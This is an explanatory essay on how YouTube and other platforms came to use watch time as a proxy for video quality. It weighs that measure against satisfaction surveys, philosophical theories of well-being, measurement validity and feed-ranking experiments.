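# Engagement as a proxy for video quality: the ethics of recommending videos for time spent watching

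## How did watch time come to stand for video quality?

YouTube, TikTok, Netflix and similar services hold far more video than any person could look through, so they use software called a recommender to pick what each person sees next. On YouTube, it fills the homepage, the "Up next" panel beside a playing video, and the feed of short vertical clips called Shorts. Arab News (2017), in *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos*, reported YouTube's own figure that recommendations drove 70 percent of total viewing time, up from 40 percent in early 2014.

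A recommender needs some way to tell better recommendations from worse ones, but a platform can't record quality directly, only what viewers do. Engagement is anything a viewer does with a video that the platform can record, such as clicking, watching, liking, sharing or commenting. Watch time, the minutes a person spends on a video or in a whole session, is one kind of engagement. Retention is whether people come back on later days or months. (Creators also say "audience retention" for how much of a video people sit through, which is closer to watch time.) When a company uses a number like these in place of something that matters but is hard to measure, the number is a proxy. YouTube made watch time its main proxy in 2012, largely to replace a worse one.

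### How a recommender ranks videos

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at Google, describe the usual design of a large video recommender in *Learned Ranking Function*. The system first selects a short list of candidates from the whole library. According to Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, YouTube uses several methods to gather a few hundred candidates. One method finds videos on the same topic as the current one, and another finds videos that people often watch together with it.

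A model then predicts how likely this viewer is to click on each candidate, how many minutes they would watch after clicking, and how likely they are to like it. A formula combines the predictions for each video into one score, and the system sorts the list by that score. A last pass adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole, for example by keeping near-identical clips from filling the screen.

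The textbook formula is a weighted sum. If $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k$ are the predictions for a video and $w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_k$ are weights, then

$$\text{score} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \cdots + w_k s_k.$$

Wu and colleagues give this as their example of the hand-designed formulas used at Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. The weights reflect human judgement, because someone chooses either the weights themselves or the target that a search procedure tunes them toward.

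Suppose a viewer has just searched for a boxing match, and the recommender has three candidates. The numbers here are invented.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched if clicked | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "KNOCKOUT!!!" (a man in his living room talks about the fight) | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Footage of the fight | 10% | 8 | 0.8 |
| A long documentary about one of the boxers | 4% | 15 | 0.6 |

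Ranking by clicks puts the man in his living room first, the footage second and the documentary last. Ranking by expected minutes puts the footage first, the documentary second and the man last. A weighted sum of the two columns can put either the footage or the man's misleading video first, depending on the weights, even if viewers' preferences stay the same. The footage ranks first if a click counts for as much as five minutes of viewing, but the misleading video does once a click counts for more than six.

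### Where the target sits

"YouTube maximises watch time" can be a claim about the company, one team, the test a change must pass, or the formula above. In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false.

The top-level company goal works much like a sales target. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that YouTube uses such metrics to steer most business and technical decisions, including how it pays its staff. The goal gives employees a reason to build things that raise the number, though it doesn't rank videos itself.

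Teams have narrower goals than the company, and a team can meet its own goals while making the company's results worse. YouTube recommends videos separately on its homepage, watch page and search page. Someone who ignores every suggestion on the watch page may go back to the homepage and find something better, so leaving the watch page has some value to YouTube as a whole. Wu and colleagues ran an experiment in which they set that value to zero in the watch-page ranking. The watch page's own contribution to YouTube's satisfaction metric rose by 0.2 percent, but the metric for the whole platform fell by 0.46 percent.

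Before releasing a change to everybody, engineers test it in a controlled experiment called an A/B test, comparing randomly chosen users who get the changed version with users who don't. The differences that decide a launch are small. YouTube launched the first version of the ranking system that Wu and colleagues built after it beat its predecessor by 0.21 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 0.04 to 0.38).

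The standard for passing a test varies, even among industry papers from 2026. *NEXT* (2026) reports a test on a short-video platform with roughly 100 million users. It lists a 0.53 percent rise in watch time and a similar rise in the number of distinct videos shown under "User Satisfaction and Content Discovery", treating watch time as satisfaction. *AutoLR* (2026) describes software that automates much of this research, and total consumption time is one of three headline numbers in its launch records.

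*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce the number of videos skipped within three seconds and increase the number of videos per session. Total view time served as a guardrail, a number that must not fall by much. Videos per session rose from 28.5 to 31.2, while total view time and likes hardly changed.

Of these levels, only the ranking formula directly affects the order of videos. But watch time can shape the formula without being one of its terms. If a company launches only changes that maintain or raise watch time, then after hundreds of launches the formula will favor long watching.

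### From clicks to minutes, 2012

YouTube's first recommendations were barely personalised. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), the engineer Cristos Goodrow recalled that in 2008 the system ranked videos by popularity and produced one big "Trending" page that few people used. Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011, when his team put views above everything else. According to his account in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the engineers then applied machine learning to the recommender and set it to maximise clicks, and view counts shot up.

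Goodrow's team then found that many viewers were hopping from one video to the next. Someone who wanted footage of a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about it. They would try another video, and another, and the system would count each click as a success. The team concluded that how long viewers stayed with a video was a better estimate of its value to them than whether they had clicked on it.

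*Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that, from the following week, YouTube would suggest videos mainly by time watched, though clicks would still count. It compared the existing method to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. After the change, daily views immediately fell by about 20 percent, and creators telephoned to report that the site was broken. One, who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow described as misleading, told Goodrow that he would have to go back to work. Goodrow said that as many people visited the site as before and that they were watching for longer.

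YouTube began rewarding watch time in its recommendations in March 2012 and published its full case for the change in August. Business Insider dates the change to 15 March. YouTube's British creator blog announced it on 12 March as still a week away, which conflicts with that date, but the American original probably went up a few days earlier, since the British blog ran behind on other posts too. The British blog carried the company's longer explanation, *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), on 6 September, whereas Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* places that post in August. On 12 October, YouTube announced that search results would also reward time watched, and again dated the change to suggested videos to March.

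That August post comes closest to a founding statement for watch time. YouTube's viewers were watching over 4 billion hours a month, the company wrote, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had a lot of room to grow. It would now favour videos that increased a person's viewing on YouTube, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter", so the target was the whole session. Some creators had been shortening their videos so that people would watch a larger share of each one, and YouTube told them this would not help.

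YouTube also stated its central premise in the post, writing that if viewers watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Two sentences later, it added that more watching means more revenue for creators. YouTube earns more too, since longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements, as Business Insider noted. Viewer satisfaction and revenue were both reasons to adopt the same policy, so it is impossible to tell from the company's statements which was decisive.

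Total viewing time may not have risen, although YouTube reported an immediate and lasting increase. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* (2012) reported that total time had fallen along with views since January, while the average time spent on a video grew from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. An analyst cited in VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* (2012) found that time per viewer had increased over the year. The sources disagree about the total, and only YouTube has the logs, but people evidently stayed longer with each video.

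The claim in the engineering literature was more modest than the blog's. In *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin of Google wrote that ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that people do not finish, and that watch time "better captures engagement". They wrote of engagement rather than value or happiness, and conceded that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction".

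I would put the lesson of 2012 no higher than they did.

Watch time distinguishes well between the fight footage and the living-room video, because the footage gives viewers what they came for and the living-room video doesn't. The documentary also delivers what it promises. If viewers spend longer on it than on the footage, or the reverse, the video they watch longer may be more valuable, or it may only be longer, or they may be too tired to stop.

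### "Not all watchtime is equal"

Within a few years, YouTube's own engineers had similar doubts. Jim McFadden, who worked on recommendations there, said in a story Arab News ran that he had watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and thought it really good, yet there was "nothing really in our data about how much I like this". He worried that people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights and make-up tutorials were a waste.

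From January 2017, the recommender drew on a large, continuing survey that reached nearly 10 percent of users. In one version, people rated a recently watched video on a five-step scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". A spokeswoman later told Bergen and Shaw that the shift to satisfaction came in 2016. Even so, the 2017 story described maximising viewing time as YouTube's main goal.

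Goodrow expressed a similar doubt in the AI Podcast's *YouTube Algorithm Basics*. He restated the 2012 premise, saying that the time someone spends on a video is related to the value they get from it, though perhaps not perfectly. As a counterexample, he described clicking through television channels late one night and ending up watching *Under Siege 2*. The next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed or read a book.

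Zhao and colleagues showed in 2019 how a recommendation system can account for such doubts. Their model for YouTube predicts both engagement (clicks and time spent) and satisfaction (likes, dismissals and ratings). The system combines these predictions by weighted multiplication instead of addition, which makes it harder for a high prediction on one measure to offset a low one on another. Engineers tuned the weights by hand until both engagement and satisfaction did well, so people still decided how to trade one off against the other.

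In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues describe another problem with any measure based on behaviour. A person may watch a video because the system put it at the top rather than because they liked it best. A model trained on those records partly learns the previous model's rankings. They added a component that estimates the effect of a video's position so that the ranking can discount it.

In April 2019 Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced two new internal metrics over the previous two years. One tracked total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that do something more constructive than keep people on their phones. Anonymous sources familiar with the plans said the company had not yet decided how the quality metric would work. But it already influenced recommendations, search results,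 advertising and payments to creators. YouTube declined to comment on the new metrics and would not say whether it had abandoned the old one.

Goodrow gave a public definition two years later. "Not all watchtime is equal," he wrote in a 2021 post that described what YouTube calls valued watch time. The company asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars and to explain why. It counts the time as valued only if the rating is four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded, and it holds back some real answers to check the predictions.

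In the boxing example, suppose a viewer who clicks has a 20 percent chance of giving the living-room video four or five stars, a 50 percent chance for the fight footage and a 90 percent chance for the documentary. If the rating does not depend on how long the person watched, the expected valued minutes are 0.04, 0.4 and 0.54. The documentary now ranks first, though it was last by clicks and second by minutes. The measure still depends on video length, because a superb two-minute explanation can count for at most two valued minutes, while a pleasant hour-long video can count for sixty.

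Predicted ratings are also biased. In *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people rate familiar things higher, so a model trained on ratings keeps recommending what a person already watches. Their correction divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos of the same familiarity. If predictions average 4.5 for channels a person watches often and 3.6 for new ones, a familiar video at 4.5 and a new one at 3.6 both score 1. YouTube has launched this correction. Ren and colleagues cite steady overall watch time as one of the results in its favour, so in 2026 YouTube still considered watch time, the older measure, when it judged a change to the newer one, predicted ratings.

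### What YouTube says it aims for now

YouTube says on its help page for creators, online in 2026, that its algorithm aims to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Watch time is not one of these goals, but the system still learns from how long and how much of a video people watch, among other things. On a companion page for viewers, YouTube says surveys help the system understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". A YouTube factsheet sorts the evidence about a video's performance into appeal (whether people click), engagement (how long they watch) and satisfaction (likes, dislikes and surveys). YouTube also demotes some videos that come close to breaking its rules, however well their audiences rate them.

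"Long-term viewer satisfaction" may be a different aim from watch time. The best technical evidence on this is the system that Wu and colleagues describe. It maximises a running total of a person's satisfaction with the videos they watch, counting later visits somewhat less than the present one, while keeping several secondary objectives above set minimums. Wu and colleagues do not name these objectives. If watch time is one of them and its minimum is high, the system could behave much like one that maximises watch time outright.

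Outsiders cannot find this out. YouTube publishes lists of signals but not their weights. In 2017 it released no recommendation or satisfaction data for individual videos, and in 2019 it declined to tell Bergen and Shaw how it uses metrics to rank videos. Its help pages don't report what share of all watch time counts as valued, or whether that share has grown since 2012.

Researchers have tried to infer how the recommender works from the videos it shows. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared simulated viewers who spent longer on videos about a chosen geopolitical theme with simulated viewers who watched every video for the same short time. YouTube recommended more videos on that theme to the first group. This shows that watch time affects recommendations on Shorts, but the test cannot show how much it matters compared with a survey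 answer.

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) uses real viewing histories from the audience-measurement firm Nielsen. The histories record what people watched but not what YouTube recommended to them, so the study used automated accounts to replay each history and record the top 30 recommendations after every video. This gives an approximate list of what YouTube offered each viewer. YouTube keeps internal the weights that rank the list and the goal its engineers chose them to serve.

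## What does "quality" mean for a video, and what makes a measure of it sound?

Someone who had YouTube's weights would still have to decide what a good video is before judging whether the weights were right. On the Artificial Intelligence podcast in 2020, Lex Fridman told Cristos Goodrow that he had found superb videos with 57 views, and asked how anyone knows that something is good. Goodrow replied that it depends on the kind of video. He said that quality news needs a journalism department with reporters and fact-checkers, and that quality in science or medicine has a lot to do with the expertise and credibility of the video's makers. The best prank or Minecraft video, he said, might be the one people most enjoy and watch to the end, or the one that still satisfies them when YouTube asks the next day.

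Goodrow assesses news videos by who made them and prank videos by how viewers respond. This division is too simple, because a Minecraft tutorial can give wrong instructions and a viewer can find a well-sourced news report useless.

### Four meanings and one late film

"Quality" covers at least four things: fit, or how well a video matches what a particular viewer wants; merit, or how good it is of its kind; benefit, or what it does for the viewer's life; and its effect on others. Goodrow's own example of a wasted evening is the action film *Under Siege 2*. If YouTube had recommended it, and he had watched all hundred minutes or so and woken up wishing he had gone to bed, the film would rate differently on each of the four.

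Whether the film fitted his wishes depends on when you ask him. At midnight he could have switched it off but kept watching, while the next morning he would rather have slept. Watch time records what he did at midnight, not what he would have preferred the next morning.

Someone who knows the genre could judge the film's merit as an action film by its stunts and plot, and Goodrow's regret the next morning wouldn't change the verdict. Watch time is poor evidence of merit, since people finish mediocre films and abandon difficult good ones. Where accuracy matters, YouTube also relies on human judges. Goodrow told Fridman that the company instructs its reviewers to favour scientific consensus and demonstrated expertise, sends the same item to several of them, and trains models on their decisions.

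Expertise is also a proxy for quality, because an expert newsroom can get a story wrong, and experts disagree about standards. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop on recommenders, describes panels of journalists and technologists who tried to define goals for selecting news. One of the journalists said that the profession's confusion about its own principles "has only travelled downstream to platforms".

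How much the film benefited Goodrow depends on what he would have done instead. A hundred minutes of distraction may have been his best option if he would have lain awake worrying, but if he would have slept, the film left him tired at work. YouTube's logs don't show which he would have done.

Even here, one person's viewing slightly affects other people. YouTube's recommender links videos that the same person watches close together, so a tired viewer's drift from video to video influences what it recommends to others.

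Some videos matter mostly for their effect on people other than the viewer. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that recommendations can affect people who never use the platform, for example by sending crowds to a previously obscure place. The paper also cites evidence that misinformation about COVID-19 helped the virus spread by lowering vaccination rates, though nobody had directly studied the role of recommendations. A viewer may enjoy a false video about vaccines, finish it and give it five stars, but YouTube can't use the watch time or the rating to measure the effect on people that viewer later infects.

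### What an hour of watching is worth to the viewer

Goodrow also told Fridman that, ideally, everybody would feel that YouTube "enriches their lives". That is a hope about well-being, which philosophers define as how well a person's life goes for that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into those based on pleasure, on desire and on a list of objective goods.

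Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, the value of a pleasure depended mainly on how long it lasts and how intense it is. If $i(t)$ is the intensity at minute $t$, and negative when the experience is unpleasant, then the pleasure in an hour of watching is

$$\int_0^{60} i(t)\,dt.$$

To find out whether an hour of video made the viewer's life better, a hedonist would take the pleasure it gave and subtract the pleasure that the next best use of the hour would have given. Watch time measures only the 60 minutes, so it would rank videos well by pleasure only if the pleasure they gave were all about equally intense.

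Bentham's view also lets length make up for almost anything. The Encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a choice between eighty years of fulfilling human life and an indefinitely long life as an oyster that feels some faint pleasure. If only duration and intensity count, the oyster's life must be the better choice once it is long enough, and many people reject that conclusion. Similarly, a ranking by minutes will place enough hours of mildly pleasant clips above even the best documentary.

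John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that pleasures differ in quality as well as in duration and intensity. To compare two pleasures, he would ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they morally ought to, that one is more valuable. If they would choose it even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, its higher quality outweighs the difference in quantity. When these people disagree, the majority decides.

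Mill acknowledged that people who know both kinds of pleasure often choose the lower. He thought temptation led them to choose the nearer good although they knew it was worth less, and he doubted that anyone still capable of enjoying both had ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower". On that view, Goodrow can judge the film better the next morning than at midnight. Viewing records include both calm and tempted choices, and counting minutes cannot distinguish between them.

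Mill also thought that people easily lose the capacity for higher pleasures if they don't use it, and then take up lower ones because those are the only ones they have access to or can still enjoy. If he was right, someone who has been shown only short clips for years is not a competent judge of long documentaries, and their star ratings are no more decisive than their watch time.

Mill's test ranks kinds of pleasure, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular documentary suits a particular person on a given night. Critics have also long objected that if a pleasure can be better because it is nobler, Mill is no longer measuring pleasure.

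Desire theories judge how well off people are by whether they get what they want. They became dominant with welfare economics, partly because economists could observe choices more easily than pleasures. In the simplest version, a person is better off the more their present desires are fulfilled. By that standard, the film was good for Goodrow for as long as he wanted to keep watching.

Derek Parfit devised a case that shows the problem with adding up satisfied desires. In it, a drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which a free and unlimited supply satisfies. If more satisfied desires always made a life better, people would have a reason to start taking the drug. By the same reasoning, an endless feed that creates the wish for one more clip and then satisfies it would be good for people.

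One repair to the desire theory of well-being gives priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, such as the desire not to be an addict. Another relies on what the person would want if fully informed. Under either, an hour of watching makes the viewer's life better only if it fits what they want for their life as a whole or would want if fully informed. Their behaviour during that hour may not reveal whether it does.

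Asking people to look back on what they watched doesn't settle how good it was. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) wrote a dialogue set in an invented technology company whose executives need a single number to optimise. One executive proposes engagement, with an occasional question about whether people are doing what they most want to do. Another proposes minimising regret. The company's ethicist objects that people who regret one choice might have regretted the alternative even more, and that people without regrets may not know what they missed. One of her own proposals is to learn from the engagement and regrets of similar users who have more life experience, much like Mill's judges.

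According to objective list theories, some things are good for people beyond pleasure and satisfied desire, such as knowledge or friendship. On this view, an hour-long physics lecture could benefit a viewer who was bored throughout if the lecture was good, while an hour of pleasant background noise might add very little. Time spent watching matters only because learning takes time. The common complaint is that such theories are élitist. A hybrid theory avoids this complaint by counting the listed goods only when the person also enjoys or wants them, so the lecture would not benefit the bored viewer. But even someone who holds an élitist theory of what is good for people can oppose all interference with how they live, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

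### When a measure is valid

To measure quality in any of these senses, someone has to choose something a platform can record and show that it corresponds to that sense. Social scientists do this when they measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or quality of life, and Stray and colleagues apply social scientists' standards to recommenders. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures.

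Watch time is about as reliable as a measure can be, since two engineers who add up the minutes in the same log will get the same total. Its validity is harder to establish. A valid measure should be plausible on its face, and watch time is, because people seldom keep watching something they hate. A valid measure should also cover every relevant part of the idea, but as a measure of merit, watch time leaves out accuracy. It should agree with other accepted measures of the same thing, such as item surveys, in which viewers rate a particular video. And it should differ from measures of other things, whereas watch time depends heavily on the video's length and the viewer's free time.

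A measure can also be valid for some people and misleading for others. Stray and colleagues note that if older people read more slowly than younger ones, time spent on an item will overstate how satisfied the older people are.

### Why a good indicator can be a bad target

Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. A correlation is enough for an indicator, so an analyst can reasonably use watch time to guess which of last month's videos people valued. But if watch time is a target, value also has to rise when engineers change the recommender to increase watch time.

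Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, explain the difference with streaming subscriptions. People with more free time watch more, and they are also more likely to keep paying. In a simplified version of their model, $S$ is how much a person watches, $Y$ is how long they keep the subscription and $U$ is their free time:

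$$S = \gamma U + \eta, \qquad Y = \beta S + \delta U + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of extra watching on the subscription, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the effects of free time, and $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ stand for everything else, unrelated to free time and to each other. An analyst comparing subscribers will see the covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y) = \beta \operatorname{Var}(S) + \gamma\delta \operatorname{Var}(U).$$

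The second term can make this positive even when $\beta$ is zero or negative. If an engineer increases watch time without increasing viewers' free time, for instance by making the next video start automatically, the effect depends only on $\beta$.

The same reasoning applies to value. Someone interested in volcanoes will watch a film about them for longer and get more out of it. Automatic play adds viewing time without making anyone more interested in volcanoes.

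Bibaut and colleagues describe an even worse case, the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises the short-term measure but lowers the long-term result. In an invented example, a service with a hundred subscribers changes its recommender. Ninety of them would have stayed anyway, and the change makes them watch ten minutes more a day. The other ten were already thinking of leaving. They watch five minutes less, and two of them cancel. Average watching rises by 8.5 minutes a day, but fewer subscribers stay.

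Short-run and long-run effects seem to have opposite signs only rarely. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought the two effects usually have the same sign. It cites an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

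But the participants named changes to content-quality signals as one of three areas where reversals are more common. YouTube once demoted videos that it considered "trashy" or too much like tabloid stories. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5 percent less, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group. If YouTube had judged the change by watch time at three weeks, it would have rejected it. YouTube could try the change only because it had a way to identify trashy videos without relying on watch time.

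Even the long-run results in these examples are business results, such as more watching or more return visits. Goodrow said that coming back on another day is probably the simplest sign that someone found value in YouTube, because people don't return to things they find no value in. But Parfit's drug user returns to the drug every morning without finding value in it.

### Estimating value from one trusted signal

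In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) concede that nobody observes value, then ask what a platform would need to know to estimate it. They worked with Twitter, a mainly text-based service, and their evidence covers three days of responses to notifications, such as an alert that several people had liked a post.

They treat value as a hidden variable $V$, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. Everything the user does next, such as clicking, replying or lingering, is evidence about $V$, and some behaviours are stronger evidence than others. The recommender should rank by

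$$P(V = 1 \mid \text{behaviours}),$$

the probability that the user values the item given everything they did. This replaces the hand-chosen weights of the usual formula.

To estimate that probability, Milli and colleagues draw a diagram of which behaviours depend on others. For example, a user has to open a post before replying to it. They then pick one behaviour whose meaning they trust, called the anchor. They use clicking "See less often" as the anchor, and assume that users never click it on a notification they value.

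A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one trusted signal can give meaning to all the others. Suppose users value half of their notifications and never press the button on those. If they press it on 5 percent of all notifications, they must press it on 10 percent of the ones they don't value. Suppose they also press it on 1 percent of the notifications they reply to and 4 percent of the ones they click. If the 10 percent rate holds in both groups, then 10 percent of the notifications they reply to are unwanted, compared with 40 percent of the ones they click. This shows, without anyone having to choose weights, that a reply is stronger evidence of value than a click.

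The 10 percent rate did not hold on Twitter. Users were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening a notification, probably because they had to look at it before judging it. A model that ignored this treated clicks and opens as evidence of dislike, and it put the probability of value after a click at 0.316, below the starting assumption of 0.5. The results became sensible once the researchers let clicking and opening directly affect the chance of pressing the button.

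| What the user did | Probability of value, ignoring the need to look first | Probability of value, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0 | 0 |
| Clicked | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched a video in the post | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Marked the post as a favourite | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Lingered for more than 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

In the full model, lingering on a post for more than 20 seconds is stronger evidence of value than marking it as a favourite. A defender of watch time could fairly cite this result, but it depends on several assumptions, and spending 20 seconds on a post is very different from spending a hundred minutes on a film.

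The anchor has to mean what the researchers think it means. They warn against using favourites, for example, because people also mark posts to save them for later or to end a conversation. The anchor has to carry information about value whatever else the user did, and no other behaviour may depend on it. Once someone has pressed the button, whether they had clicked first must also make no difference to the estimate.

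The researchers set the overall share of valued notifications at one half. This mainly fixes the scale, so video watching's score of 0.772 places it between clicking and favouriting and does not mean that users valued 77 percent of the videos they watched. To estimate how clicking and opening relate to value, the researchers compare notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its recommender chose, and assume that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this step a heuristic, and note that if the recommender was optimized for clicks, people may click on its choices more for reasons other than value.

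Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence for the validity of their measure: whether the recorded behaviours cover enough of what "value" means, whether people act for the reasons the model assumes, whether the results fit together as theory predicts, whether the results agree with outside evidence such as surveys, and what happens when a platform uses the measure. The paper gives results only for the third kind, how well the estimates fit together. They reject increased engagement as a test because the measure is supposed to differ from engagement.

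The last kind of evidence matters most when a measure is used as a target, because a measure tends to become less informative when a platform maximises it. Even an ordinary product change can alter what a behaviour indicates. Milli and colleagues observe that watching a video on Twitter presumably became a weaker sign of value when videos began to play automatically. Fitting the model to new data can correct for that, provided that the anchor's relationship to value hasn't changed.

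The choice of anchor also determines which kind of quality the model estimates. If YouTube used the button that dismisses a video, long late-night viewing would probably count as strong evidence of value, because Goodrow, absorbed in his film at midnight, would not press the button. If YouTube used ratings from the next morning and he gave the film one star, the same hundred minutes could count against it. To estimate the accuracy of a news report, or the harm a video does to people who never see it, YouTube would need a trusted signal from someone other than the viewer.

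## What is the best case for treating time watched as a sign of value?

No platform has a trusted measure of everything a video does to its viewers, so an engineer who picks watch time only has to show that it beats the other available signals. There is a serious case that it does. People give up other uses of their time to watch, and the platform records the minutes for every viewer. Its staff don't have to decide what is good for other people, and viewers can stop coming back if the measure goes badly wrong.

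### Time as a price

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study what shoppers want without asking them. If someone buys tea when they could have afforded coffee, they reveal that they prefer tea, and a consistent shopper will then buy coffee only when they can't afford tea. This approach, called revealed preference, assumes that people's choices show what they want. Samuelson's rule only tests whether those choices are consistent. To treat watch time as a sign of value, a defender must also assume that people know what they are choosing and that getting what they want is good for them.

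Most people watch YouTube without paying money, but they give up time they could have spent sleeping, seeing friends or watching another video. A click takes almost no time, and viewers decide to click before seeing the video, based on its title and picture. Once they are watching, they know more about what they are getting and can leave at any moment. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow compared this to shopping for a camera. A salesperson can tell you which model most people buy, but could give you better advice if customers came back and said how much they liked their cameras.

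Other platforms' experience supports him. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms. Participants said that how long someone spends on an item predicts retention better than whether they saw it.

A little algebra shows how far the argument goes. Let $m(s)$ be what minute $s$ of a video is worth to the viewer, and let $w$ be what they would get from a minute of the next best thing. Someone who chooses well keeps watching as long as $m(s)$ is at least $w$, and stops at minute $T$. It follows that

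$$\int_0^T m(s)\,ds \;\ge\; wT.$$

Watch time, unlike a click, therefore indicates a minimum value for a video. If someone watches for twenty minutes, the video must be worth at least as much to them as whatever else they could have done in that time.

But the viewer's gain is what remains after subtracting the cost,

$$G = \int_0^T m(s)\,ds - wT,$$

and $T$ does not determine $G$. Suppose a viewer values free time at 10 cents a minute. An hour-long show must be worth at least $6 to them, but if it is worth $6.10, watching it leaves them only 10 cents better off. A two-minute video on restarting a boiler costs them 20 cents of time and may save a $150 repair bill. By minutes, the show beats the boiler video thirty to one. The minutes are the price of the video, and a shop that sorted its goods by price would not be sorting them by how much they help the customer.

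The floor also rises with $w$. A nurse who spends a ten-minute break on a video gives up more than someone at home with flu, so the same ten minutes set a higher floor for the nurse's video. The floor holds only if the viewer stops at the right moment. The inequality can fail if impulse keeps them watching after $m(s)$ has dropped below $w$, or if the next video starts by itself and stopping takes more effort than continuing.

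Time watched is the most reliable sign of value when it compares videos that one person watched in the same sitting. Writing for YouTube in 2021, Goodrow gave the example of a tennis fan who watches 20 minutes of Wimbledon highlights and a few seconds of match analysis. The same person made both choices with the same free time, so it is reasonable to infer that they preferred the highlights. The inference gets weaker as the videos differ more in length or the viewers differ more in how much free time they have.

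### What people do when the ranking changes

If people spend their time on what they value, they should spend less time on a platform when it stops ranking by predicted engagement. Platforms have tested this by showing some users posts in roughly chronological order, newest first. The tests were run on social media, and those on Twitter and its successor X involved mostly text.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, a 2023 paper in *Science*, reports the best-known experiment comparing algorithmic and chronological feeds. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. Twitter had kept a comparison group on a chronological feed since 2016, and *Bonsai* (2025) gives a figure for that group from November 2021. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and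 colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023.

| Test | Length | People on the chronological feed, compared with the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time, and still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time |
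| Twitter, from 2016 | Several years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |
| X, 2023: people who had been using the chronological feed | 7 weeks | Engagement lower by 0.14 standard deviations |
| X, 2023: people who had been using the ranked feed | 7 weeks | Engagement lower by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance |

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found 1.5 fewer retweets per user on average, but more retweets than usual in about a third of months.

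These results show that ranked feeds outperform chronological ones, but they are much weaker evidence that engagement is the best signal to rank by. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the ranked feeds in these tests used many signals besides predicted engagement, including quality filters. The chronological feed was also a weak competitor. On Facebook in 2020, its share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70 percent higher than the ranked feed's, and some people may have used it less because it showed them more junk. An expert commenting for Tech Policy Press concluded that a chronological feed "is not a reasonable alternative", partly because people like its content less.

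A test of short videos found a much larger effect. Instagram gave most users Reels, its feed of short clips chosen mainly from strangers' accounts, and withheld it from a comparison group. People with Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on Instagram, opened the app over 10 percent more often and were about 5 percent less likely to stop using it.

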